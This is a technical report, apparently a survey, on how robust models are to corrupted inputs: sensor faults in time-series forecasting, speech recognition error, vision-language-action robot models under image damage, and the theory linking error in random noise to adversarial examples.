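$$\text{bias: } x_t+3s\qquad \text{linear drift: } x_t+3s\,\frac{t}{T-1}\qquad \text{stuck sensor: } 3s$$

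At full severity, a biased sensor reads three standard deviations too high. A stuck sensor is faulty even at severity 0, because it always reports its average value. Across all the models, stuck sensors were the most harmful fault, with an average error 1.92 times the clean error, and gentle clipping of extreme readings was the least harmful, at 1.07 times.

Brandt and colleagues compared six ordinary models and three specially trained versions of one of them, a transformer called TST. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and has no special protection against faults, ranked best on average for error under faults. ModernTCN, a neural network, was the most accurate on clean data, but faults multiplied its error by 2.1 on average, the largest increase among the nine models.

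That factor would mislead someone choosing a model to monitor heart rate. With one faulty sensor, ModernTCN's average error was 5.3 beats per minute, while CatBoost, another tree-based model, had an error of about 9.0 even with every sensor working. ModernTCN was still more accurate, although it lost much more of its accuracy under faults. For tyre temperature in the car data, ModernTCN had the largest error of all the models under faults, so the choice of model should depend on the task.

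Adversarial training, which uses input changes chosen to make the model fail, reduced TST's average error under faults from 1.72 to 1.25 times its clean error. For heart rate, the ratio improved only because the clean error nearly doubled, from about 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute. The error under faults also rose, from 12.5 to 15.4.

A simpler method did very well when the operator knew which sensor had failed. One version of TST was trained with whole sensors switched off at random. When the operator replaced the faulty readings with the sensor's average, this version's error was only 3.4% higher than on clean data, and it kept its performance better than any other model on all nine datasets. For the robot, detecting a broken sensor may therefore help more than training the network to cope with every possible fault.

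On the chemical plant, most models stayed within 1% of their clean error. Averaging across sensors may partly explain this. The plant has 33 sensors and the benchmark damages one at a time, so a fault in any one of them may barely change the estimate.

### Speech

If the robot also obeys spoken commands, the engineer needs a corruption test for sound. A typical program combines an echo with background noise:

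$$y=h*x+g\,n$$

Here *x* is the clean recording, *n* is the noise, and *h* is the room's response to a short click, including all the echoes. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the speech. The factor *g* sets the noise to a chosen number of decibels below the speech. Echo and noise need separate tests because echoes come from the speech and get louder with it, so speaking up helps only against the noise.

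The output is a sequence of words, and a single missing word would put every later word in the wrong place. Testers therefore first find the best alignment between the output and the correct text, and then compute the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words in the correct text. If somebody says "do not enter the aisle" and the recogniser leaves out "not", the word error rate is 20%. Leaving out "the" also gives 20%, although only the first mistake sends the robot into the aisle. The rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser may produce any number of extra words from background noise. For a recording that contains only noise, *N* is 0 and the rate is undefined, so the engineer should count false commands per hour instead.

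### What carries over between sensors

For every type of sensor with detailed results, the best model depends on the kind of damage, so the results for each kind are more useful than the average. Accuracy on clean data is a less dependable guide. Higher clean accuracy goes with better absolute performance under damage for most driving models, but only weakly for optical flow and not at all for ModernTCN on tyre temperature.

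A ranking of the most dangerous corruptions for one sensor does not carry over to another. Darkness can ruin a camera-only detector but leaves a LiDAR scanner's laser pulses largely unaffected. Noise that moves FlowNet2's estimates by about a pixel can make a stereo model's distances useless.

These benchmarks don't test joint failures. *Robo3D* applies one corruption at a time, and MuViS-C damages one sensor at a time. In a cold store, frost can cover both of the robot's cameras while fog weakens the LiDAR. BEVFusion scored well with black camera images, but the LiDAR was working perfectly in those tests, so the score doesn't show how it would perform when both sensors are impaired.

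## When the perception component controls a robot

Every test so far used images or recordings that the tester could prepare in advance. This works for a classifier, because its answer to one image does not affect the next image. When the output controls a robot, each action changes what the camera records next.

Suppose the warehouse robot gets an arm and has to lift a box from a shelf. From a blurred frame, its perception component estimates that the box is two centimetres further left than it is, and the arm follows that estimate. The next frame shows the box to the right of the gripper, so the arm can correct its course and loses only a fraction of a second. But if the gripper tips the box over, all later frames show a scene unlike those in training, and further mistakes become more likely. A fixed set of test images contains neither the correction nor the tipped box.

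The tests below use vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. It learns mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. It normally doesn't output object labels or bounding boxes, so the tester has to judge its perception by what the robot does.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a VLA makes a serious mistake with probability ε at each step of a task with *T* steps. If the robot never recovers, a mistake at step *t* spoils all the remaining steps, and the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

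$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

If the robot recovers from each mistake after *k* steps, the number of spoiled steps is only about ε*Tk*. With ε = 0.001, *T* = 200 and *k* = 5, that is about 1 spoiled step, compared with about 20 if the robot doesn't recover. Doubling the length of the task raises these numbers to about 2 and 80.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this difference to explain a result in *RobustVLA*. They added noise to the movement commands of π0, a widely used VLA. Noise at 2.5% of the allowed maximum cut its success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% π0 failed completely. They argue that a model trained on a fixed set of recordings has little experience of recovering from mistakes, so one mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. This is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate this effect, because noisy commands also make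 the gripper less precise at every step.

### Success rate under corruption

Testers score a VLA by its task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task within a time limit. To measure it under a corruption *c*, they damage every frame on its way to the model:

$$a_t=\pi\big(c(x_t),\,\ell\big)\qquad\qquad s_{t+1}=g(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step *t*, $x_t$ is the camera image of that state, and ℓ is the instruction. The model π outputs the action $a_t$, and *g* is the physics that produces the next state.

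The error rate per image is a poor predictor of the robot's success rate. Suppose the perception component misreads 2% of frames, independently of each other, and a task takes 200 frames. The robot succeeds only 1.8% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰) if a single misread frame ruins the task, but practically always if it takes ten misread frames in a row. In reality the mistakes also cluster, because a box that the component can't recognise from one angle stays unrecognised until the robot moves.

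A success rate doesn't show how a robot failed. Stopping in front of a shelf and knocking it over each count as one failure, so an engineer should count collisions separately.

Testing in a loop is also slower, because the program has to corrupt each frame while the robot waits. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left glass blur out of most of its tests because the blur took too long to compute. Two models that start from the same scene receive different images after their first action, so a tester can pair their results by starting scene but not by image.

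### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out 40 household tasks, divided equally into four suites: Spatial (the same objects in different arrangements), Object (different objects), Goal (the same scene with different goals) and Long (tasks with several stages). Many VLAs now complete over 95% of the tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far that success depends on the standard conditions. They varied seven factors one at a time: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the image quality, which they call sensor noise. They generated 2,000 test tasks for each factor.

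| Success rate | Unchanged | Noise | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 97.6% | 76.3% | 57.9% | 30.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 75.8% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
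| Nora | 87.9% | 17.6% | 4.0% | 41.1% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 30.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 73.8% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 90.6% | 50.8% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

The noise column covers motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur and fog, but not random pixel noise. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA do almost equally well on clean images, but blur and fog lower OpenVLA-OFT's score by 20 points and UniVLA's by 70, a difference an engineer could not have predicted from the clean scores.

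Moving the camera harmed all ten models more than blur and fog did. Changing the robot's starting pose also did more harm than blur and fog to all except Nora, WorldVLA and UniVLA. These comparisons depend on how strong the changes were. Fei and colleagues call them modest, but some moved the camera to twice its usual distance or swung it around the scene within cones of up to 75 degrees. A new starting pose also isn't a corruption as this report uses the term, because it changes which movements are correct. The camera result still matters in practice, since a knocked camera mount may be a bigger danger to the warehouse robot than a dirty lens.

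A second camera on the robot arm's wrist seems to help a lot. OpenVLA-OFT completed 76.7% of the tasks under blur and fog, but a version with only the outside camera completed 51.4%. The two versions were also trained differently, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because a version with the wrist camera that was trained on all four suites together scored 76.3%. The wrist camera had an unfair advantage in the viewpoint tests, because Fei and colleagues moved only the outside camera.

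The tasks are also sorted into five difficulty levels, which are easy to confuse with severity levels. A task is at level 1 if all four reference models solved it and at level 5 if none did. Those models' success rates must therefore fall to zero at level 5, however strong the change, so the curves don't show how the models respond to stronger blur.

### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues also applied two changes at once. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six kinds of change, leaving out the instructions, with 2,000 attempts per pair. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without any change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If the two changes ruin attempts independently of each other, the shares of success that remain should multiply:

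$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}}=\frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}\cdot\frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

Fei and colleagues express the difference as a covariance, which is negative exactly when the left side is smaller than the right. With 97.1% as the success rate without changes, blur and fog gave these results:

| Blur or fog together with | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| new background | 63.1% | 51.1% |
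| new lighting | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| new object layout | 52.8% | 44.6% |
| new camera viewpoint | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| new starting pose | 28.8% | 22.2% |

All 15 pairs of changes had lower success rates than expected from multiplying the rates for each change alone, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. If both changes mainly ruined the same hard tasks, the pairs would have done better than that product, so a fair number of attempts must survive either change alone but not both. A new background lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 11 points by itself, but by another 20 when added to blur or fog. An engineer who multiplies the results of single tests will therefore overestimate how well the robot copes with combined bad conditions.

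### The same noise on different tasks

Fu and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions at levels 3 to 5 to LIBERO, with 500 attempts for each suite, corruption type and level. They compared four existing models with their own StableVLA, a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. The table shows success on clean images and under the strongest Gaussian noise. The last row is a version of StableVLA they rejected, which uses a different function (softmax) in one step.

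| Clean → level 5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0 → 0.0% | 69.6 → 0.0% | 74.0 → 0.0% | 55.5 → 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6 → 67.8% | 98.4 → 21.2% | 96.8 → 56.0% | 94.4 → 13.8% |
| π0.5 | 98.4 → 29.8% | 99.4 → 58.4% | 97.2 → 21.6% | 92.0 → 13.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.0 → 32.4% | 96.8 → 0.0% | 97.4 → 26.0% | 94.4 → 1.0% |
| StableVLA | 96.2 → 74.0% | 98.8 → 64.8% | 98.0 → 53.2% | 93.6 → 25.0% |
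| Softmax variant | 72.2 → 9.4% | 96.0 → 83.0% | 97.2 → 41.8% | 93.2 → 3.4% |

The contrast between tasks is clearest in the softmax variant. On clean images, it completed well over 90% of both the Object and Long tasks. Under the same noise, it completed 83.0% of the Object tasks but only 3.4% of the Long ones.

Task length explains much of the low success rate on the Long suite. If a Long task were like two short tasks in a row, its success rate would be the product of theirs. StableVLA completed 53% to 74% of the tasks in the other three suites, which predicts 28% to 55% on Long. Its actual rate was slightly below that range, at 25.0%. For π0.5, the same calculation predicts 5% to 34%, and the actual rate was 13.0%. This check is rough because the suites also differ in their scenes and objects.

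Task length cannot explain the results on the Object suite, where π0.5 did better than on any other suite and VLA-Adapter failed every time. Sensitivity to noise therefore depends on the combination of task and model.

Robustness also depends on the type of corruption. Under the strongest elastic transform, which warps the image, π0.5 completed every Object task and OpenVLA-OFT completed 36.0% of them. Under the strongest Gaussian blur, π0.5 completed no Object or Spatial tasks, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 46.6% of the Spatial tasks. Strong JPEG compression barely affected either model on most suites.

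As with still images, a higher level can do less harm than a lower one. On the Object suite, VLA-Adapter's success rate under snow was 63.0% at level 3, 7.6% at level 4 and 59.2% at level 5. On the Goal suite, four of the five main models also did better at level 5 than at level 4. This suggests that the cause is the snow program's settings rather than a peculiarity of one model.

The reported 8.2% success rate for π0.5 under level 3 brightness on the Goal suite is probably a misprint, since its rate at level 4 is 97.2%. If the true value is 98.2%, the model's average at level 3 on that suite is 92.2% instead of the published 87.2%, and StableVLA's lead shrinks from 6.2 points to 1.2.

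### Robustness from ignored inputs

A model can score well when an input is changed either because it handles the change or because it never used that input. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only 15.6 points, to 81.5%. They suspected that the model made little use of the instructions, and they tested this and its use of the cameras by removing or reversing inputs.

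| Control | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All camera images black | success close to zero | that the models replay a memorised movement without using the cameras |
| Only the outside camera black | 43.0% to 67.3% for three models | that the models can't work without the outside view |
| Blank instruction | OpenVLA-OFT almost unchanged on the Object suite | that its stable score there shows an understanding of language |
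| Instruction and goal changed to another object in the scene | success close to zero | that the models follow the instruction whenever there is one |

The blank instruction alone could not show whether OpenVLA-OFT ignored instructions, because the model might have followed them when it had them and guessed the task from the scene when it didn't. But when the instruction asked for butter instead of alphabet soup, the arm still picked up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket. Unfamiliarity with the new task doesn't explain this, because the robot completed the old task instead of failing at the new one.

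It is more accurate to say that OpenVLA-OFT neglects the instruction when the scene makes the task clear than to say that models ignore language completely, as Fei and colleagues write. With reworded instructions, the model completed 99.0% of tasks on the Object suite of their final benchmark, but only 53.2% on the Goal suite. All Goal tasks share one scene, so the image doesn't show which task the robot should do. Rewording the instructions would not have affected a model that ignored them. These figures are hard to reconcile with their report that removing the instruction caused a significant loss only on the Long suite.

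Several models with a wrist camera lost only about 10 points when the lighting changed. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the wrist camera's close-up view, which changes less with the light. The black-frame control supports their explanation, since the wrist view alone was enough for many tasks. These results don't show that the models can recognise objects in unusual light through the outside camera.

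Five of the ten models performed almost as well when extra objects appeared in the scene, which suggests that they recognise the right one. But success dropped sharply when the target was moved, so the models may have partly memorised where to reach. A robot using such a model could work reliably in fog and still miss a box that someone has moved.

A tester can use the same approach for any corruption by comparing the robot's success on damaged frames with its success on black frames. Saxena and colleagues did something similar with vision-language models by removing the picture from each question. If the warehouse robot stacks boxes equally well in clear air, in thick fog and with its cameras covered, the fog test hasn't measured anything about its vision.

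### Restoring the image first

One way to protect a VLA without changing it is to repair each frame before the VLA receives it. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network for this, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT). The researchers collected frames from successful runs, damaged them in five ways and trained the CRT to recover the originals. They also trained a second network to tell restored frames from real ones, and trained the CRT to fool it, which discourages blurry output.

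They tested the method in simulation on the ten tasks of the Long suite with π0.5 and the much smaller SmolVLA.

| Success rate | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 89% | 43% | 33% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Gaussian noise (σ = 0.20) | 87% | 79% | 13% | 4% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 89% | 1% | 15% |
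| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 87% | 0% | 3% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 11% | 15% |

The recovery from 2% to 87% is impressive. But with Gaussian noise, π0.5 did worse after restoration than before it, although Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list this result among the recoveries. The percentages are whole numbers, so each may be based on about 100 attempts, in which case the drop could be due to chance. Even so, there is no sign that restoration helps π0.5 with this kind of noise.

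Restoration also lowers success on clean images, especially for the small model. On Meta-World, a second set of simulated tasks, the CRT raised SmolVLA's success on damaged images by an average of 10 points but lowered it on clean images from 58% to 47%. Leaving the CRT on all the time would therefore improve SmolVLA's overall success only if images had these kinds of damage for more than half of the robot's working time. For π0.5 on the Long suite, about 3% of the time would be enough. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching the CRT on only when the system detects damage. The result would then depend on a detector that they have not yet tested.

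The tests also overstate how well the method works, because the CRT trained on the same five kinds of damage and the same tasks as in the test, using one successful run per task. This matters most for the black square. The frame doesn't show what is behind it, so the CRT has to fill the gap with what was usually there in training. In a warehouse, such a network could fill in an empty aisle where a person is standing, and the restored frame would look undamaged.

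Speed also limits restoration, because the robot has to wait for each frame to be restored. The CRT takes 10 to 50 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues tested an older method, BYOVLA, which uses other large models to find and repaint the regions of an image that disturb the VLA. It raised π0's success rate on damaged images by an average of 4.0 points. Each attempt at a task took about nine minutes of computing with BYOVLA, 50 times as long as the roughly 11 seconds with their own method.

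### Training against many kinds of damage

RobustVLA, Guo and colleagues' own method, changes the training instead. Blurring an image of a bowl doesn't move the bowl, so the correct movement stays the same. The method therefore penalises the model when its movement for a damaged image differs from the demonstrated one. It also adds small worst-case changes to the demonstrated movements, so that the model learns to tolerate imprecise actions.

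With many kinds of damage available, the training program must decide which to use next. Easy kinds waste time, and a fixed order may neglect the hard ones. RobustVLA picks the kind *i* with the highest value of

$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

at training step *n*. Here $r_i$ measures how much this damage currently raises the model's training error, and $n_i$ counts how often the program has already used it. The first term favours damage that hurts most. The second grows for kinds that the program has neglected, so it retries them now and then, and the constant α sets how often.

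| Success rate on LIBERO | π0 | π0, damage chosen at random | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
| Colour jitter | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| External force on the arm | 37.1% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 disturbances | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

Training on randomly chosen damage helped with noise and dead pixels but made other results worse, and it lowered the average slightly. RobustVLA improved on π0 for all 17 disturbances and lost only half a point on clean images. Without the selection rule, its average was 69.3%, so the rule accounts for about half the gain.

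The main doubt, which Mintun and colleagues raised about augmentation for classifiers, is that the training disturbances seem to be largely the same types as those in the test. The gain was 3.7 points for external force, which Guo and colleagues give as an example of a disturbance not used in training, compared with 42.4 points for Gaussian noise.

Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs. These runs varied the cameras, lighting, backgrounds, objects, instructions and image quality, using settings that differed from those in the test. Success under new viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and under blur and fog from 78.6% to 89.3%. Success with changed starting poses, which the training runs did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

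### Changing the network or adapting at work

Fu and colleagues wanted robustness without training on damaged images. In many VLAs, a small network called a projector passes the output of the vision part to the language part. They found that damage to the image distorted the signals especially strongly at this point. StableVLA therefore adds a second path beside the usual projector. This path measures how strongly the channels of the visual signal vary together across the image and lets related channels influence each other through gates between 0 and 1:

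$$A=\sigma(\tau\,Q^{\top}K)$$

*Q* and *K* hold the channel values, τ is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. Fu and colleagues argue that noise is unrelated to the objects in the picture, so its gates should be close to 0. But the printed formula gives an unrelated pair a gate of σ(0), which is one half. Their derivation contains an extra term that could push the gate towards zero, but the network's formula omits it, so the design may work for a different reason than the one they give.

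The new path seems to help on LIBERO. At level 5, averaged over the corruption types, StableVLA beat VLA-Adapter, on which it is based, by 19 to 41 points depending on the suite. The new path may not account for the whole gain, because Fu and colleagues compared their newly trained model with a published copy of VLA-Adapter and tuned one setting separately for each suite. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, they retrained VLA-Adapter themselves, and the advantage was small. At level 5, StableVLA completed an average of 1.51 out of five tasks in a row, and VLA-Adapter completed 1.44.

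A VLA could also adapt while it works, as some image classifiers do, but the kind of collapse Hwang and colleagues saw would do more harm in a robot. The robot's bad movements would change what its camera sees, and the VLA would then have to adapt to those images, whereas a classifier receives the same test images even as it collapses. A test of such a system should start with clean frames, run many tasks without a reset, and count how often adaptation makes the system fail a task that the original model would have completed.

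### Tests on physical robots

Fu and colleagues also ran their comparison on a two-armed robot with cameras on its head and wrists. It had to pick up and place objects, throw a small basketball, pour water and pack a doll into a box. They added noise and blur to the images by computer, but they damaged the view physically as well, by putting oil or a plastic cover on the lens. Their published table gives the drop from each model's clean score. Converted into success rates and averaged over the four tasks, the results are:

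| Success rate | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Oil | Plastic cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.5% | 20.8% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 57.5% | 7.5% | 23.3% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| StableVLA | 60.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

StableVLA had the smallest drops, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the three. But π0.5 completed more tasks than StableVLA with blur, oil and the plastic cover, because its clean score was much higher. An engineer who expects oil on the lens has no reason to prefer StableVLA based on these results. StableVLA's lead over VLA-Adapter is more convincing, since it did better in all 16 combinations of task and damage.

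Each of those combinations was tested only 10 times per setting. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is 31 points for 10 attempts and 15 points for the 40 attempts behind each figure for oil. It is therefore uncertain whether π0.5 or StableVLA performs better with a dirty lens.

Guo and colleagues used a single robot arm with an outside camera and a wrist camera, and trained the models on 25 demonstrations per task. Without disturbances, all methods succeeded every time. Under four groups of disturbances, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of 40 attempts at the first task, moving a bowl, and RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 65.0% and 95.0%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The disturbances included a neon light, extra objects, badly calibrated motors and misheard speech, while the image noise was again computer-generated. The researchers left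 out pushes against the arm because these could have damaged it.

In these two studies, the only physical damage to a lens was the oil and the plastic cover, with 80 attempts per model. The simulated results may well carry over to real lenses, but these experiments are too small to show how closely.

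## How errors in random noise imply adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an adversary has changed slightly to make one particular model fail, such as a frame that looks normal to people and clearly shows a person, but that the warehouse robot's network labels "clear". Ford, Gilmer, Carlini and Cubuk argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that such pictures should surprise nobody, given how many mistakes networks make in random noise. Their argument has four steps:

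1. Random noise and adversaries run into the same set of errors.
2. If that set has a flat edge, the error rate in noise determines how far away the nearest error is.
3. Whatever shape the set has, an ordinary error rate in noise means that at least half of the noisy pictures lie close to an error.
4. In real networks, clean pictures lie close to an error too, at roughly the distance that a flat edge would give.

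### One set of errors

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. With these numbers as coordinates, each picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. For example, changing one value by 0.3 and another by 0.4 moves a picture by 0.5.

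The error set *E* contains every input the network mislabels. Ford and colleagues define corruption robustness as the share of noisy pictures that fall outside *E*, and adversarial robustness as the share of clean pictures that lie farther than a fixed distance from it. Testing with random noise therefore measures the volume of the error set around a picture, giving more weight to places where noise often lands. An attack measures the distance from the picture to the nearest point in the set.

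Whether and how an error set's volume is related to its distance from an input depends on the set's shape. Random noise almost never hits the error set of Classifier A from the first section, yet an adversary can reach it from every frame by changing one pixel.

### The formula for a flat boundary

The decision boundary is the surface where the network's label changes. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its boundary is flat, and the error set for a given picture is the half-space made up of everything on the far side of that boundary.

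Let $x_0$ be a clean, correctly labelled picture at distance $d$ from the boundary. Let $w$ be the direction from $x_0$ to the nearest point on the boundary, written as a list of $n$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. A noisy copy of the picture is $x_0+\sigma z$, where $z$ is a list of $n$ independent draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise.

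The noise carries the copy towards the boundary by σ(*w*·*z*), where *w*·*z* is the sum of the products of matching entries. This sum is itself a random number *Z* from the same normal distribution, however many entries there are. The copy gets the wrong label if σ*Z* is greater than *d*, so the error rate in noise, μ, is

$$\mu=P(\sigma Z>d)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that *Z* is at most *t*. Solving for the distance gives

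$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of Φ. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, because *Z* falls below −2.33 in 1% of cases. The minus sign makes the distance positive whenever the error rate is below one half.

Suppose a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, from the clean picture. The squared length of *z* is a sum of *n* squares that average 1, so a typical noisy copy is about σ√*n* from the clean picture. For CIFAR-10, that distance is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, which is more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. An adversary who spread a change of 0.23 evenly over the picture would alter each value by about one grey level on the 0–255 scale, whereas the noise typically alters each value by about 25.

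### Why the number of dimensions matters

Adding dimensions moves the noisy copies farther away but doesn't change the distance to the nearest error. If a picture had only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. With 3,072 values, the noise pushes the picture in thousands of directions, nearly all of them parallel to the boundary. Only the push along *w* changes the picture's distance to the boundary, and its typical size is 0.1 in any number of dimensions. An adversary puts the whole change into that direction.

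The same fact can be described geometrically. The noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the clean picture. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface is near its equator, so a flat cut that removes even 1% of the surface must pass very close to the centre.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) showed that for linear classifiers, the gap between random and worst-case changes grows in proportion to √*n*. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extended the analysis to networks whose boundaries curve only slightly, and to changes that are partly random and partly chosen.

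Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, kept the length of the noise fixed and varied the number of dimensions. If the noise moves a picture to a random point within a distance *r*, the chance of crossing a flat boundary at distance *d* is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

If *r* is ten times *d*, this limit is 49% in three dimensions, 11% in 300 and about one in ten million in 3,072.

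The half-space formula also shows how hard it is to move the nearest error away by reducing the error rate in noise:

| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error, if the boundary is flat |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in a billion | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for that distance to exceed 5.

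### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so the formula might not apply to them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975, holds for error sets of every shape, including scattered fragments. Take the noisy copies of one picture and let $\epsilon^*$ be the median distance from a copy to its nearest error. If the error rate μ is at least one half, $\epsilon^*$ is 0. Otherwise

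$$\epsilon^*\leq-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with equality if the error set is a half-space. The right-hand side is the same expression as the distance in the linear case.

The proof starts from the usual form of the theorem. Suppose the error set swells by ε in every direction, so that it now includes all points within ε of an error. Among all sets that catch the same share of noisy copies, a half-space gains the fewest new copies when it swells. With *q* for the distribution of the noisy copies and *d*(*x*, *E*) for the distance from a copy *x* to its nearest error, every error set therefore does at least as well as a half-space:

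$$P_{x\sim q}\big(d(x,E)\leq\epsilon\big)\ \geq\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

At ε = $\epsilon^*$, the left side is one half by definition, so the right side is at most one half. Since Φ(0) is one half, the expression in the large brackets is at most zero, and rearranging this inequality gives the limit on $\epsilon^*$.

If a network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies must lie within a distance of 0.23 of an error. A different training method or architecture can change this only by lowering the error rate in noise.

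However, the theorem does not limit the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. A network could label everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 picture correctly and everything farther away wrongly. At σ = 0.1, it would get about 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and a typical copy would lie only 0.17 from an error, which is within the theorem's limit. But the nearest error to the clean picture would be 5.71 away, so no small change to that picture could fool the network. The distinction matters less for a robot in a dim aisle, because its camera delivers only noisy frames, although their noise is not exactly Gaussian.

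Other researchers have looked for a similar limit based on errors on clean images. This works if the clean images are packed closely enough that most of them lie near any sizeable set of errors. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated this limit for standard image datasets. In most settings, the best networks trained against attacks were much more vulnerable than the limit required, so this packing cannot be the only reason for adversarial examples.

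### The distance measurements of 2019

The argument for clean pictures therefore rests on experiments. Ford and colleagues tested five networks. Three were trained on CIFAR-10: one in the ordinary way, one with noisy pictures and one with adversarial examples (adversarial training). The other two were the copies of Inception v3 from the paper's JPEG comparison.

For each test picture, they found the noise strength σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is 2.33σ away. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack moves the picture in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond a set distance.

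Most results were close to the line for a flat boundary. The network with adversarial training deviated most, and its errors were farther away than the line predicts. The evidence for the fit is a set of plots where each point is the median of 50 pictures, so individual pictures could deviate a lot without showing up. The attack also stopped at a distance of 1, so the results don't show how far the most robust pictures were from an error.

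Two individual pictures show how rough the prediction can be:

| | CIFAR-10 picture | ImageNet picture of a panda |
|---|---|---|
| Noise strength σ | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Predicted distance to an error | 0.081 | 0.246 |
| Distance found by an attack aiming for one particular wrong label | 0.159 | 0.189 |

(For the CIFAR-10 picture, the paper gives an error rate of 0.21%, which would make the predicted distance 0.115. The printed 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

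For the panda, an attack that could target any wrong label found an error at a distance of only 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. The two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because the prediction is based only on noisy copies that the network mistook for a miniature poodle. But the nearest error of any kind can be much closer than the errors found with random noise in one category.

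PGD can also miss the nearest error and so overestimate the distance to it. A stronger attack could therefore move the points below the line, which would mean that adversarial examples are closer than the error rate in noise suggests.

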